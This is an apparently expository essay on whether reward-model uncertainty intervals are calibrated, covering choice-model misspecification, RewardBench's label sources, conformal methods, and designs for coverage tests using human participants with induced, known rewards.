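- A single language model that runs 20 times with random parts of its final representation switched off.
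- A single linear layer with a bell-curve prior on its weights and a bell-curve approximation to the posterior.

The first three use the spread between the scores as a proxy for uncertainty. Only the linear layer starts from an explicit prior and approximates a posterior.

Each method gives an answer a score and a standard deviation, and the interval extends a fixed number of standard deviations either side of the score. That number is 2 for the small networks and the random switching, but 0.5 for the linear layer. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, these intervals hold 95% and 38% of the probability, respectively. The paper states no nominal coverage for the intervals to match.

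The linear layer's standard deviations are also smaller than the usual approximation would give. To save computation, the method drops a weight that each comparison would normally carry. That weight is at most a quarter, so dropping it makes each comparison count at least four times as much. Where the data outweigh the prior, the standard deviation is at most half as large as it should be.

The paper measures the calibration of predictions with the expected calibration error. It sorts the test comparisons into bins by predicted probability, and then computes

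calibration error = Σ (share of comparisons in bin) × |observed frequency − average prediction|

A second metric applies to the bounds. The lower bound on the probability that one answer beats another comes from the lowest score in the first answer's interval and the highest score in the second's. After sorting the comparisons by this bound, the metric is

bound error = Σ (share of comparisons in bin) × max(average lower bound − observed frequency, 0)

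If the lower bounds in a bin average 60%, the bin's error is 0.05 when the answers win 55% of the time and zero when they win 70% of the time. Each comparison is included in both orders, so using the upper bounds instead gives the same result.

The bound error therefore penalises only bounds that the observed frequencies violate. Very wide intervals pass, because a lower bound near 0% is almost never too high. Zero-width intervals also pass if the predictions are calibrated, because the lower bound then equals the prediction, which matches the frequency. The interval from the wrong β passes as well. Violations can also cancel within a bin. Suppose the lower bound is 65% for every pair, and people prefer the first answer 90% of the time in half the pairs and 50% in the other half. The average is 70%, so the bin shows no violation, even though the bound is too high for half the pairs.

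*RewardUQ* also has a ranking score that does penalise excessive width. A prediction counts as confident when the two answers' intervals don't overlap. Confident correct predictions raise the score, and confident wrong ones lower it. Extremely wide intervals always overlap, so they score zero. The ranking score measures whether the intervals are useful for telling answers apart, not whether they contain the answers' true scores.

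The researchers chose each method's settings on the UltraFeedback dataset and tested the trained models on the RewardBench benchmark. With the 0.6-billion and 4-billion-parameter versions of the Qwen3 language model, all four methods had a calibration error below 0.1 and a bound error below 0.01. Across a wider range of models and training data, the bound error typically stayed below 0.04, though it rose sharply for the ensemble of small networks on a 32-billion-parameter model. No method was best throughout, and the choice of method mattered less than the size of the language model and whether it had already learned to score answers.

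A calibration error of 0.1 still allows large errors in the reward. If people pick an answer 73% of the time and the model predicts 63%, the model has inferred a reward gap of 0.53 between the two answers, but under the Bradley–Terry model a 73% rate implies a gap of 1.

### Who chose the preferred answers?

These results are weaker evidence about human choices than they seem. UltraFeedback's preference labels come from AI, so most of the reported models learned an AI's judgements. The test pairs in RewardBench are closer to human judgement, but few record which answer an ordinary user preferred.

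*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) takes its pairs from several sources. Some chat pairs compare a stronger language model's answer with a weaker one's, and others compare an answer GPT-4 rated highly with one it rated lower. In the coding pairs, the preferred answer is correct code and the other contains a bug. In many safety pairs, the preferred answer is a refusal and the other is harmful. People then checked the pairs and removed those with errors.

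The design suits a test of whether a reward model can recognise a better answer. Lambert and colleagues say that a good reward model should pick the verified answer every time. A model of human choice should instead predict how often people would choose each answer. If 73% of people would prefer one answer, an accurate model predicts 73%, but it will look underconfident on a benchmark where that answer is always the right one.

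The researchers had reason to avoid ordinary preference data, because people disagree so much that accuracy on earlier test sets tops out at 60% to 70%. RewardBench includes several older preference datasets as a separate section, but *RewardUQ* used only the four main sections. The benchmark's leading model in the 2024 paper scored 97.3% on reasoning, one of the main sections, but 74.3% on the older datasets.

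Later work supports the quality of RewardBench's labels but not their use as a sample of human preferences. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), three annotators each judged 50 of the pairs that the best models most often got wrong. Their majority verdicts matched RewardBench's labels 98% of the time. But all three were senior doctoral students in computer science, so this mainly shows that experts recognise the intended answer.

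*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) says RewardBench lacks diverse human preferences. It also reports that, among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results when the models were used to train a language model. Its alternative, PPE, includes 16,000 pairs that, according to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people labelled on Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models. Repeating the *RewardUQ* measurements on those pairs would test the predictions against real human choices, but it would not test β.

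### When raters differ

Much human feedback comes from many people with different levels of care and expertise. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, let rationality vary with what is known about the rater, such as age or education, but assume that everyone shares one reward. The probability that a rater with characteristics x prefers answer 1 to answer 0 is

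P = 1 / (1 + exp(−σ(x) × [r(answer 1) − r(answer 0)]))

The function σ(x) serves as β. Unlike the usual β, it can be negative for raters who tend to pick the worse answer. The method estimates the reward and σ(x) together, and widens the confidence intervals to account for uncertainty in σ(x).

As with β, the choices alone can't determine the scale of the reward, so Liu, Lu and Sun set one part of σ(x) in advance. For example, an engineer might set σ(x) = 1 for one group of raters and estimate σ(x) for the others relative to that group. If the first group's true σ(x) is 0.5, every estimated reward is half what it should be. Held-out choices can't reveal this error, for the same reason as before.

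In simulations, the method's 95% intervals for the reward parameters contained the true values 95.8%, 94.8% and 95.2% of the time with 200, 400 and 600 comparisons. These figures measure coverage for a single true reward, held constant across the 2,000 trials. But the simulated raters followed the method's own choice model, including the part of σ(x) fixed in advance.

Liu, Lu and Sun also use the lower ends of the intervals to choose cautiously among candidate answers. This helps only if the variance tracks real uncertainty, as Hahami and colleagues say of pessimistic rewards.

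Held-out choices can help test the strong assumption that all users share one reward. In the earlier recipe example, 70% of users prefer the version with nuts by 2, and the rest are allergic and prefer the nut-free version by 10. Given a record of who is allergic, the system can fit both groups with one reward by setting σ = 1 for the majority and σ = −5 for the allergic users. But each user's σ applies to every comparison. Suppose everyone prefers the less salty of two soups by 1. The model would predict that allergic users pick the saltier soup 99% of the time, and a few held-out soup choices would reveal the error.

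### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's predictions into sets of possible labels that contain the real label at a guaranteed rate, even if the model is wrong. The engineer fits a model to one batch of comparisons and keeps a second batch for calibration. She scores each calibration comparison by how surprising its real label was, for instance by taking minus the log of the label's predicted probability. With 999 calibration comparisons and a 95% target, she uses the 950th smallest score as a threshold. For a new comparison, the set contains every label that scores at or below the threshold.

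The set contains the next label at least 95% of the time, averaged over comparisons, if the calibration comparisons and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A set can meet this guarantee and still be uninformative. If people pick A 73% of the time in every comparison, a 95% set has to contain both A and B, so it is always right but gives no information about which one the next person will pick.

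*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) applies the idea to numerical scores. The reward model predicts a range of scores for an answer, and the calibration step adjusts the range so that it contains a new score at the stated rate. This guarantee applies to scores like those in the calibration data. If those scores are biased measures of what people value, the intervals will contain the biased scores at the stated rate.

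A method has to bring back the choice model to infer anything about the hidden reward. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) introduces a general way to do this, and Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply it to preferences between language model answers in *LatentCP-DPO*. They start from a conformal set of labels and keep every reward under which the choice model gives that set a high enough probability.

Suppose the label set may miss the next label 5% of the time, and the reward set may miss the true reward 10% of the time. The method then keeps every reward under which the next label has at least a 50% chance of being in the label set. If it excludes the true reward, the label had more than a 50% chance of falling outside the label set. Since labels fall outside at most 5% of the time overall, the method excludes the true reward at most 10% of the time.

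The result is valid but coarse. If the label set contains only A, the method keeps every gap of zero or more, so the engineer learns that A is at least as good as B but not by how much. If the set contains both answers, the method keeps every possible gap.

The 50% in this argument comes from the choice model, so the guarantee weakens if that model is wrong. Liu, Xu and colleagues prove that

chance of missing the true reward ≤ α × (1 + Δ/γ)

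Here α is the allowed miss rate for rewards (10% in the example) and γ is the allowed miss rate for labels (5%). Δ is the average difference between people's real choice probabilities and those the choice model gives at the true reward. For the person with a gap of 1, the real probability of picking A is 73%, but a model with β = 2 gives 88%. If every comparison were like this one, Δ would be 0.15 and the limit on the miss rate would rise from 10% to 40%. If γ were 1% instead of 5%, the limit would reach 100% and the theorem would guarantee nothing.

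Held-out choices can't be used to measure Δ either. The fitted model estimates the gap as 0.5, and at that value its predictions are perfect. The error appears only when the gap is set to its true value, which the engineer doesn't know.

Each of these guarantees covers something different:

| Method | What it covers | What the guarantee requires |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal set of labels | The next label, on average over comparisons | Exchangeable comparisons |
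| *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* | The next score of the same kind, on average | Exchangeable scores |
| Liu, Lu and Sun | One reward that all raters share | The right choice model, including its fixed scale, and a large sample |
| Liu, Xu and colleagues | The reward differences behind the next label, on average | Exchangeable comparisons and the right choice model |

None of them guarantees coverage for a particular person's reward, and neither does prior-averaged coverage. An interval for a shared reward describes one person's values only if those values match everyone else's.

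### New tasks and other kinds of feedback

An engineer can learn more by predicting behaviour in a situation different from the one she used for fitting. In the wrong-β example, she could offer the person a choice between A with a penalty of 0.8 and B with no penalty. With a true gap of 1 and β = 1, the person takes A about 55 times in 100. The model with β = 2 and a gap of 0.5 predicts about 35 times, with a standard deviation of 7. The difference of 20 is nearly three standard deviations, so this test would probably reveal the mistake, which 10,000 more choices between A and B without the penalty would not.

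By varying the cost, the engineer can find the level at which the person picks A half the time. That level is 1, whatever β is, because a Boltzmann-rational person is equally likely to pick either option when they are worth the same. She then knows the gap in units of the cost, which the robot needs to decide whether A is worth fetching. The method still assumes that people treat the cost in the experiment as they would in real life.

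New tasks can also distinguish between rewards that the original data couldn't separate. In the two-route example, the person with weights of 3 on distance from the laptop and −1 on distance from herself gives the same ratings as someone with weights of 1 and 1, so the model predicts her further ratings of those routes perfectly. For a new route that differs only in its distance from the laptop, the posterior predicts an average rating of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.71. Her ratings will average 3, almost three standard deviations above the prediction.

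In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) test whether a reward model can adapt to preferences that weren't in its training data. Their model, ICRM, takes up to 16 example comparisons and returns a distribution over the probability that people with those preferences would pick one answer over another. More examples raised its accuracy on the RM-Bench benchmark from 60.5% to 70.8%. The researchers also reversed some of the examples in a set of moral dilemmas and checked whether the model's preferences shifted in proportion. ICRM's calibration error was lower than that of a language model acting as a judge.

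This test is harder than predicting more choices of the same kind, but it checks only the centre of the distribution, not its width. In the paper's formulas, the ideal concentration is 2 + N/λ, where N is the number of examples and λ is a setting the designers choose. With 16 examples and a predicted probability of 73%, setting λ to 1 gives a concentration of 18 and a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Setting λ to 0.1 gives a concentration of 162 and a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. The distribution also describes a choice probability, so converting it into a reward requires a value for β.

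Another test compares two kinds of feedback from the same person. If the person with a gap of 1 also gives 100 honest ratings, the ratings will average close to 1, with a standard error of 0.1. Assuming β = 2, the gap estimated from the choices is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.11. The two estimates differ by more than three standard deviations, so at least one model must be wrong, although the comparison doesn't show which.

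Agreement between choices and ratings is good evidence only if the two are unlikely to go wrong in the same way. If this person were timid and rated every difference at half its true size, her ratings would also average 0.5 and would seem to confirm the wrong estimate. A habit of favouring the first option could also distort both her choices and her ratings.

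## How can the intervals be tested on people whose reward is known?

An experimenter can test the intervals on real people by assigning the reward herself. She tells each participant what every outcome is worth, for example how much money it pays, and records what they do. The software computes a reward posterior from the behaviour alone, and she checks whether its intervals contain the values she assigned.

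Nobody has direct access to a person's true reward, which has kept most of the research in simulation. Testing on people whose reward is known avoids this problem. Chan and colleagues considered asking people to supply both their behaviour and their reward function, then trying to predict one from the other. But reporting one's values is itself a kind of behaviour, which biases can also affect. An experimenter with wrong assumptions about those biases would never discover the mistake.

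### Induced values

Economists had the same difficulty with market experiments. To check whether a market reaches the price that theory predicts, they need to know how much each buyer values the goods. Vernon Smith set out a solution, called induced value, in *Experimental economics* (1976). The experimenter uses a good that is worthless in itself, such as a token, and promises to redeem it at prices she has chosen. In a later paper, Smith gives an example in which each buyer receives a schedule that pays a little less for each additional unit.

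Suppose a buyer can redeem her first token for $5, her second for $3 and her third for $1. If tokens sell for $2 each, she gains $3 on the first and $1 on the second but would lose $1 on the third, so she should buy two. This is true whether she is rich or poor, as long as she prefers more money to less. According to Econlib, an online economics library, the method is now a standard tool of the field.

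Guaranteed payments are more reliable than payments that depend on chance because they keep a person's attitude to risk from affecting the choice. If option A pays $10 or nothing with equal probability and option B pays a guaranteed $4, A pays $1 more on average, but a cautious person may still choose B. An experimenter who treats the average payment as the true reward would then count some intervals as misses even though they describe this person correctly.

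The task also has to be hard enough for people to make realistic mistakes. Someone who reads that A pays $1 more than B will pick A every time. In the two-route example, the experimenter could instead show pictures of the routes, pay 3 cents for each unit of distance from the laptop, and charge 1 cent for each unit of distance from the participant. The participant then has to judge distances by eye and weigh them against each other. If the experimenter pays out on one comparison picked at random, the participant earns the most on average by choosing the higher-paying route every time.

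When the reward is known, an experimenter can detect the wrong β that held-out choices could not reveal. If she set the gap at 1 herself, she can see that the interval from 0.31 to 0.69 misses it. She can also compare how often the person picks A with the frequency the model predicts for a gap of 1. This comparison measures Δ, the error in the choice model that weakens the conformal guarantee for rewards.

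### Studies with assigned rewards

Several researchers have assigned rewards to real people, usually to compare learning methods. In the Lunar Lander study, for instance, Hong and colleagues set the landing pad's position.

Knox and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, taught people to judge the driving of a delivery van on a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each step cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface. The grid also had coins to collect and roadblocks to avoid. The researchers designed it so that bad driving was easy to recognise but the best route was hard to work out. Participants practised driving, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short drives. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

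The known reward was used to test two choice models. The standard one assumes that people compare the total reward collected in each drive. The other assumes that they compare regret, or how far each drive falls short of the best possible decisions. The models can disagree when one car is speeding towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet and another escapes the wall with a scrape. Total reward favours the first car, which has lost nothing so far, while regret favours the second, which has lost a little but was driven better.

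Regret predicted people's choices more accurately than total reward did, with a log loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62 (guessing gives 0.69). This is direct evidence that total reward, a common basis for choice models, describes people less well than regret does. All the participants had the same reward, though, so the study can't show whether the model's error depends on what a person values.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, used known rewards to estimate β. A person first gives feedback on rewards that the robot knows, and the robot finds the β that makes this feedback most probable. It then uses that β to infer rewards it doesn't know. In simulations, overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. When β is too high, the model gives mistakes so little probability that a single one can almost rule out the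 true reward.

Seven people then gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five assigned rewards. The researchers had made the demonstrations difficult to give. Fitting β helped the robot learn from them and did no harm with the comparisons, which were easier. But a β fitted to one reward may not suit another. For simulated people who were too optimistic, the best β varied considerably between rewards, and fitting it helped little. This work mainly measured how much reward a robot lost by acting on the posterior mean.

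In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested a method for choosing which comparisons a robot should ask about. They told 25 people to prefer routes that kept a robot arm away from electronics in one task, and routes that kept a delivery robot off asphalt in another. The median correlation between inferred and true rewards was 0.97 in the first task and 0.78 in the second. Correlation doesn't measure errors of scale, since it would be 1 even if every inferred reward were half the true one.

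Coverage is also hard to measure in that study because the researchers gave passing over electronics a weight of −2 and path length a weight of −1 (before rescaling), but the instructions described the goal only in words. A participant who cared about electronics five times as much as path length would have followed the instructions perfectly. An interval that contained her true weight could still have excluded the researchers' weight, so a coverage test has to give participants the numerical weights.

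The study closest to a coverage test is *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2024). Its robot, like the one in the study by Brown and colleagues, uses its posterior to bound how much its plan could lose, and stops asking for demonstrations once the bound is low enough. Trinh, Chen and Brown compared these bounds with the robot's loss under the true reward in simulated worlds, and the bounds held in almost all of them.

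They also recruited 11 people, who received a random reward in a gridworld and wrote their own reward for a driving task. The researchers could therefore have checked each bound against a known reward, but they instead reported how people rated the robot's final plan and how many demonstrations it needed. The average ratings were 4.31 and 4.15 out of 5. Coverage would have been hard to establish with so few people, because even if the bound had held for all 11, the data would have been compatible with a true coverage rate as low as 76%.

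A search for studies that report the coverage of reward intervals on real participants found none.

### Recovering simulated values first

Psychologists who fit models to behaviour first test parameter recovery by simulating choices from known parameter values, fitting the model to those choices, and comparing the estimates with the known values. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, call this a crucial part of any such analysis. They also warn that success is a "best-case scenario", because the process behind real behaviour is probably much more complex than any model. *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour*, a guide for psychologists, adds that the experimenter never knows the true parameters of real participants. An experimenter who assigns the rewards does know the true reward, but still doesn't know β or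 anything else in the choice model.

Recovery can also depend on which values the researcher simulates. Wilson and Collins simulated 1,000 learners, who each chose between two slot machines 1,000 times. The fits recovered β well between 1 and 10 but less well outside that range, where estimates of the learning rate were also worse. They recommend simulating the range of values found by fitting the model to real people, or as wide a range as possible if nobody has fitted it yet.

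For reward posteriors, the wide range is safer, because the prior makes fitted values vary less than the true ones. In the one-parameter example, if people's values follow N(0, 2²), the estimates after one rating have a standard deviation of only 1.12. Simulations matched to those estimates would leave out many of the people for whom the intervals work worst.

The step after recovery is to compare the model with real behaviour. Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017), in *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling*, argue that researchers should simulate the fitted model and reject it if it can't reproduce the behaviour they want to explain, even if it outperforms every rival model. Up to 82% of the modelling studies in their survey omitted such simulations.

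One of their examples shows that people may not learn the exact rewards an experimenter assigns. Participants learned by trial and error about options that gained or lost an average of 12 or 38 cents. They judged each option partly by its context, so their preferences did not rise steadily with the payoff, as they would have if they had learned the values accurately. The option that lost 12 cents was the better choice when losses were at stake, while the one that paid 12 cents was the worse choice when gains were at stake. In a coverage test, it is therefore better to tell people the payments and check that they remember them.

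### A full test

The experimenter should include rewards that are unlikely under the prior, such as θ = 4 in the one-parameter example, and assign rewards to people at random. If people chose their own, careful people might choose different rewards from careless ones, and she couldn't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the person.

Low coverage for an unlikely reward doesn't necessarily mean that the choice model is wrong, because the prior alone can cause it. To tell these causes apart, the experimenter can run the same software on simulated people with the same assigned rewards. The table shows how to interpret each comparison.

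| Source of the rewards | Source of the behaviour | What low coverage indicates |
|---|---|---|
| The prior | The assumed choice model | A fault in the computation |
| The experimenter's list | The assumed choice model | A prior that fits these rewards badly |
| The experimenter's list | Real people | A wrong choice model, if coverage differs from the row above |

If real people rate A too highly by 0.5, as in the earlier example, and each gives one rating, their 90% intervals would have the coverage shown in the last column.

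| Assigned θ | Coverage for simulated people | Coverage for people who rate A 0.5 too high |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 5% | 1% |
| −2 | 63% | 43% |
| 0 | 98% | 96% |
| 2 | 63% | 80% |
| 4 | 5% | 12% |
| Average | 47% | 47% |

The averages are the same, so an experimenter who reported only the average would miss the bias. The bias raises coverage for people with positive values, because it offsets the prior's pull towards zero, and lowers coverage for people with negative ones. Average coverage is 47%, far below 90%, because the list gives extreme rewards as much weight as ordinary ones, so the low figure isn't a sign of a bad choice model.

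The experimenter should also report coverage separately for each number of ratings. After 25 ratings, coverage would rise to 88% for the simulated people with θ = 2 or θ = −2. For the biased people, it would fall to 34% at θ = 2 and 11% at θ = −2. The experimenter can collect all 25 ratings from each person and compute intervals from the first rating, the first ten and so on.

Coverage should be reported with interval width, since a method can always raise its coverage by widening its intervals. In their simulations, Liu, Lu and Sun report coverage and average interval length for each number of comparisons. Checking more than one nominal level is also useful. *Modeling multi-agent motion dynamics in immersive rooms* does this for its simulated crowds and reports each agent separately, a format that would also suit real participants.

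The experimenter should also report what people lose when a robot acts on the posterior. The robot that halved the reward gap in the earlier example made the wrong decision when the penalty for fetching A was 0.8, but would have made the right one at 0.3. The loss depends on which decisions the test includes, so the experimenter should choose them beforehand.

She should also fix the prior, the choice model and the rules for excluding participants in advance. Suppose 120 people take part and 20 of them fail a comprehension check. If the intervals miss for 10 of the 100 who passed and 15 of the 20 who failed, coverage is 90% when she excludes those who failed and 79% when she includes them. Both figures are informative, but if she chose the exclusion rule after seeing the results, she could report whichever figure she preferred. If she fits β using assigned rewards, she needs to test the intervals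 on other rewards or other people.

### How many people?

Suppose the experimenter draws 100 rewards from the prior, assigns one to each of 100 people, and computes one 90% interval per person. As with 100 simulated trials, the standard error of the measured coverage is 3 percentage points if true coverage is 90%. She can reject the claim of 90% coverage if 16 or more intervals miss the assigned reward. With this rule, she would reject the claim 4% of the time if it were true, and 87% of the time if true coverage were 80%.

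Smaller shortfalls take more participants to detect. If true coverage were 85%, the same test with 100 participants would detect the shortfall only 43% of the time. Detecting it 90% of the time would take about 360 participants.

Failing to reject the claim doesn't establish it. If 90 of the 100 intervals contain the truth, the 95% confidence interval for coverage runs from 82% to 95%. If true coverage is 90%, the experimenter needs about 380 people to have a 90% chance of showing that it is above 85%.

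To check coverage at particular rewards, the experimenter needs a group of people for each one. With 50 people at θ = 2 and 50 at θ = −2, coverage for the biased participants in the table would differ by about 37 percentage points between the groups, with a standard error of 9. If she tests five rewards separately at the 5% level, she has a 23% chance of at least one false alarm, so she needs a stricter threshold for each.

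It is tempting to recruit fewer people and give each of them several rewards. But a person who exaggerates or misjudges distances will probably do so for every reward, so her intervals tend to succeed or fail together. With N people and m intervals each, the standard error of the measured coverage is

√[ p(1 − p)/(Nm) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) ]

where p is the true coverage and ρ is the correlation between the results of two intervals from the same person. If 20 people provide five intervals each and ρ is 0.5, the standard error is 5.2 points instead of 3. The 100 intervals are then worth only about 33 independent ones. Even with unlimited intervals from the same 20 people, the standard error would be 4.7 points.

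The same applies to several intervals from one posterior, such as those for the 64 squares of a gridworld. Results for each person are also informative, because the average can be good even when some people's intervals always miss.

### Assigned goals and people's own values

A choice model could fit people pursuing an assigned goal but not people acting on their own values, partly because people make different mistakes in the two cases. In the earlier example, a person chose between a snack now and a better meal later. If an experimenter replaces these with 1 point and 2 points and pays for all points at the end of the session, participants have no reason to be impatient. A choice model that leaves out impatience could pass this test, even though the same people would often take a real snack too early. The experimenter could use real food, but then she would no longer know exactly what each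 option was worth to the participants.

Another difference is that participants can look up the value of an assigned outcome, while few people could put a number on how much they care about keeping coffee away from a laptop. They may work out an answer only when asked. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) review evidence that judgements collected for training AI are more like survey answers than observations of stable preferences. For example, people sometimes override their own judgement when they think their answers will shape a system's behaviour.

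Their experiments show how much the setting can affect people's choices even when the reward stays the same. The researchers tried to make choices fit a particular choice model by showing people the quantities the model uses, training them to follow it, or changing only the wording of the question. The first two methods brought choices close to whichever model they were aiming for. Changing the wording had a significant effect only for some models and settings. In a follow-up, people who had to apply their training to a new task did not conform to one of the models, possibly because of fatigue.

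A choice model can fit people's behaviour in one interface and fail in another, so the experimenter should use the same interface as the real system. She should also avoid teaching the reward in a way that trains people to choose as the model assumes.

People may also bring their own values into the task. A participant who earns nothing for keeping coffee away from a laptop may still do so out of habit. The experimenter can check for this by assigning opposite rewards to different people. If the estimates average 3.5 for people with a weight of 3 and −2.5 for people with a weight of −3, something is adding 0.5 in both groups. It could be a habit of protecting laptops or a flaw in how the experiment presents the routes. If the estimates average 1.5 and −1.5 instead, the likely cause is a wrong β or a prior that pulls too strongly towards zero.

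Payment can also change people's own preferences. *Externally Provided Rewards Increase Internal Preference* found that people's preference for externally rewarded options increased, though less than for preferred options without external rewards. This is probably a minor problem in a short experiment with a clear payment scheme, but it is more serious if the experimenter later wants to measure the same participants' own values.

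Trinh and colleagues' driving task, in which people wrote their own reward functions, is a partial compromise. Participants may care more about a goal they have chosen, but 8% of their demonstrations were not the best action under the reward they had written. They may have driven badly or written numbers that didn't match what they wanted, and the experimenter can't tell which. Chan and colleagues identified this problem with reported rewards.

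The objection weakens a good result more than a bad one. If the intervals often miss when people know what they are trying to achieve, there is little reason to expect them to do better when people have vague values and face temptation. The main exception is a failure caused by the experiment itself, such as participants forgetting the payments, though comprehension checks can rule out much of this kind of failure. Good coverage supports the choice model only for tasks in which people make mistakes similar to those in the experiment.

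### Substitutes for a known reward

Researchers can also study people's own values without knowing the true reward, for example by interviewing the same person twice. Suppose she gives 100 ratings on each of two days, and each rating's error has a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two daily averages has a standard deviation of 0.14. If half of each error's variance comes from a mood that lasts all day, that standard deviation is about 1, seven times as large. In that case, repeat interviews with enough people would show that the intervals are much too narrow.

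Repeat interviews would not reveal a bias that is present on both days, such as always rating A 0.5 too high. *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes* compares parameter recovery to internal consistency, the extent to which the items in a questionnaire agree with one another, and repeat interviews check a similar kind of reliability. Disagreement between the interviews is also hard to interpret if the person's values might have changed in between. A shorter gap makes that less likely, but then she may remember her earlier answers.

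Choices that people revise after reflection or experience can expose some of the biases that repetition misses. The shopper who bought peanuts in flashy packaging might switch once someone shows her the cheaper pack. In the biased-ratings example, suppose reflection reduces the bias from 0.5 to 0.2. The average of the revised ratings is then 0.3 below the original estimate, well outside an interval that extends 0.16 on either side. The experimenter learns that the interval was wrong, but not that the revised ratings are still 0.2 too high. People may also revise an answer to seem consistent, or because living with a choice has changed what they like.

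Under strong assumptions, agreement between separate measures can be used to estimate coverage. Suppose an experimenter estimates θ for many people from their ratings, and again from their purchases in a shop. Across people, the estimates from ratings have a variance of 1.25 and a covariance of 1 with the estimates from purchases. If both measures use the same scale, and their errors are unrelated to each other and to people's true values, the covariance equals the variance of the true values. The remaining 0.25 is the variance of the errors in the ratings estimates, so those errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the posterior has a standard deviation of only 0.1, its 90% intervals contain the true value about 26% of the time.

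Errors that the two measures share cause trouble here too, as they do when comparing one person's choices with her ratings. They raise the covariance and look like real variation in people's values, which makes the estimate of coverage too optimistic. This method can't detect a bias of the same size in everyone, because such a bias changes neither the variance nor the covariance.

An experimenter could test these substitutes on participants whose reward she has set. She would collect repeat answers, revised choices and a second measure from them, then check whether each substitute identifies the intervals that miss the assigned reward.
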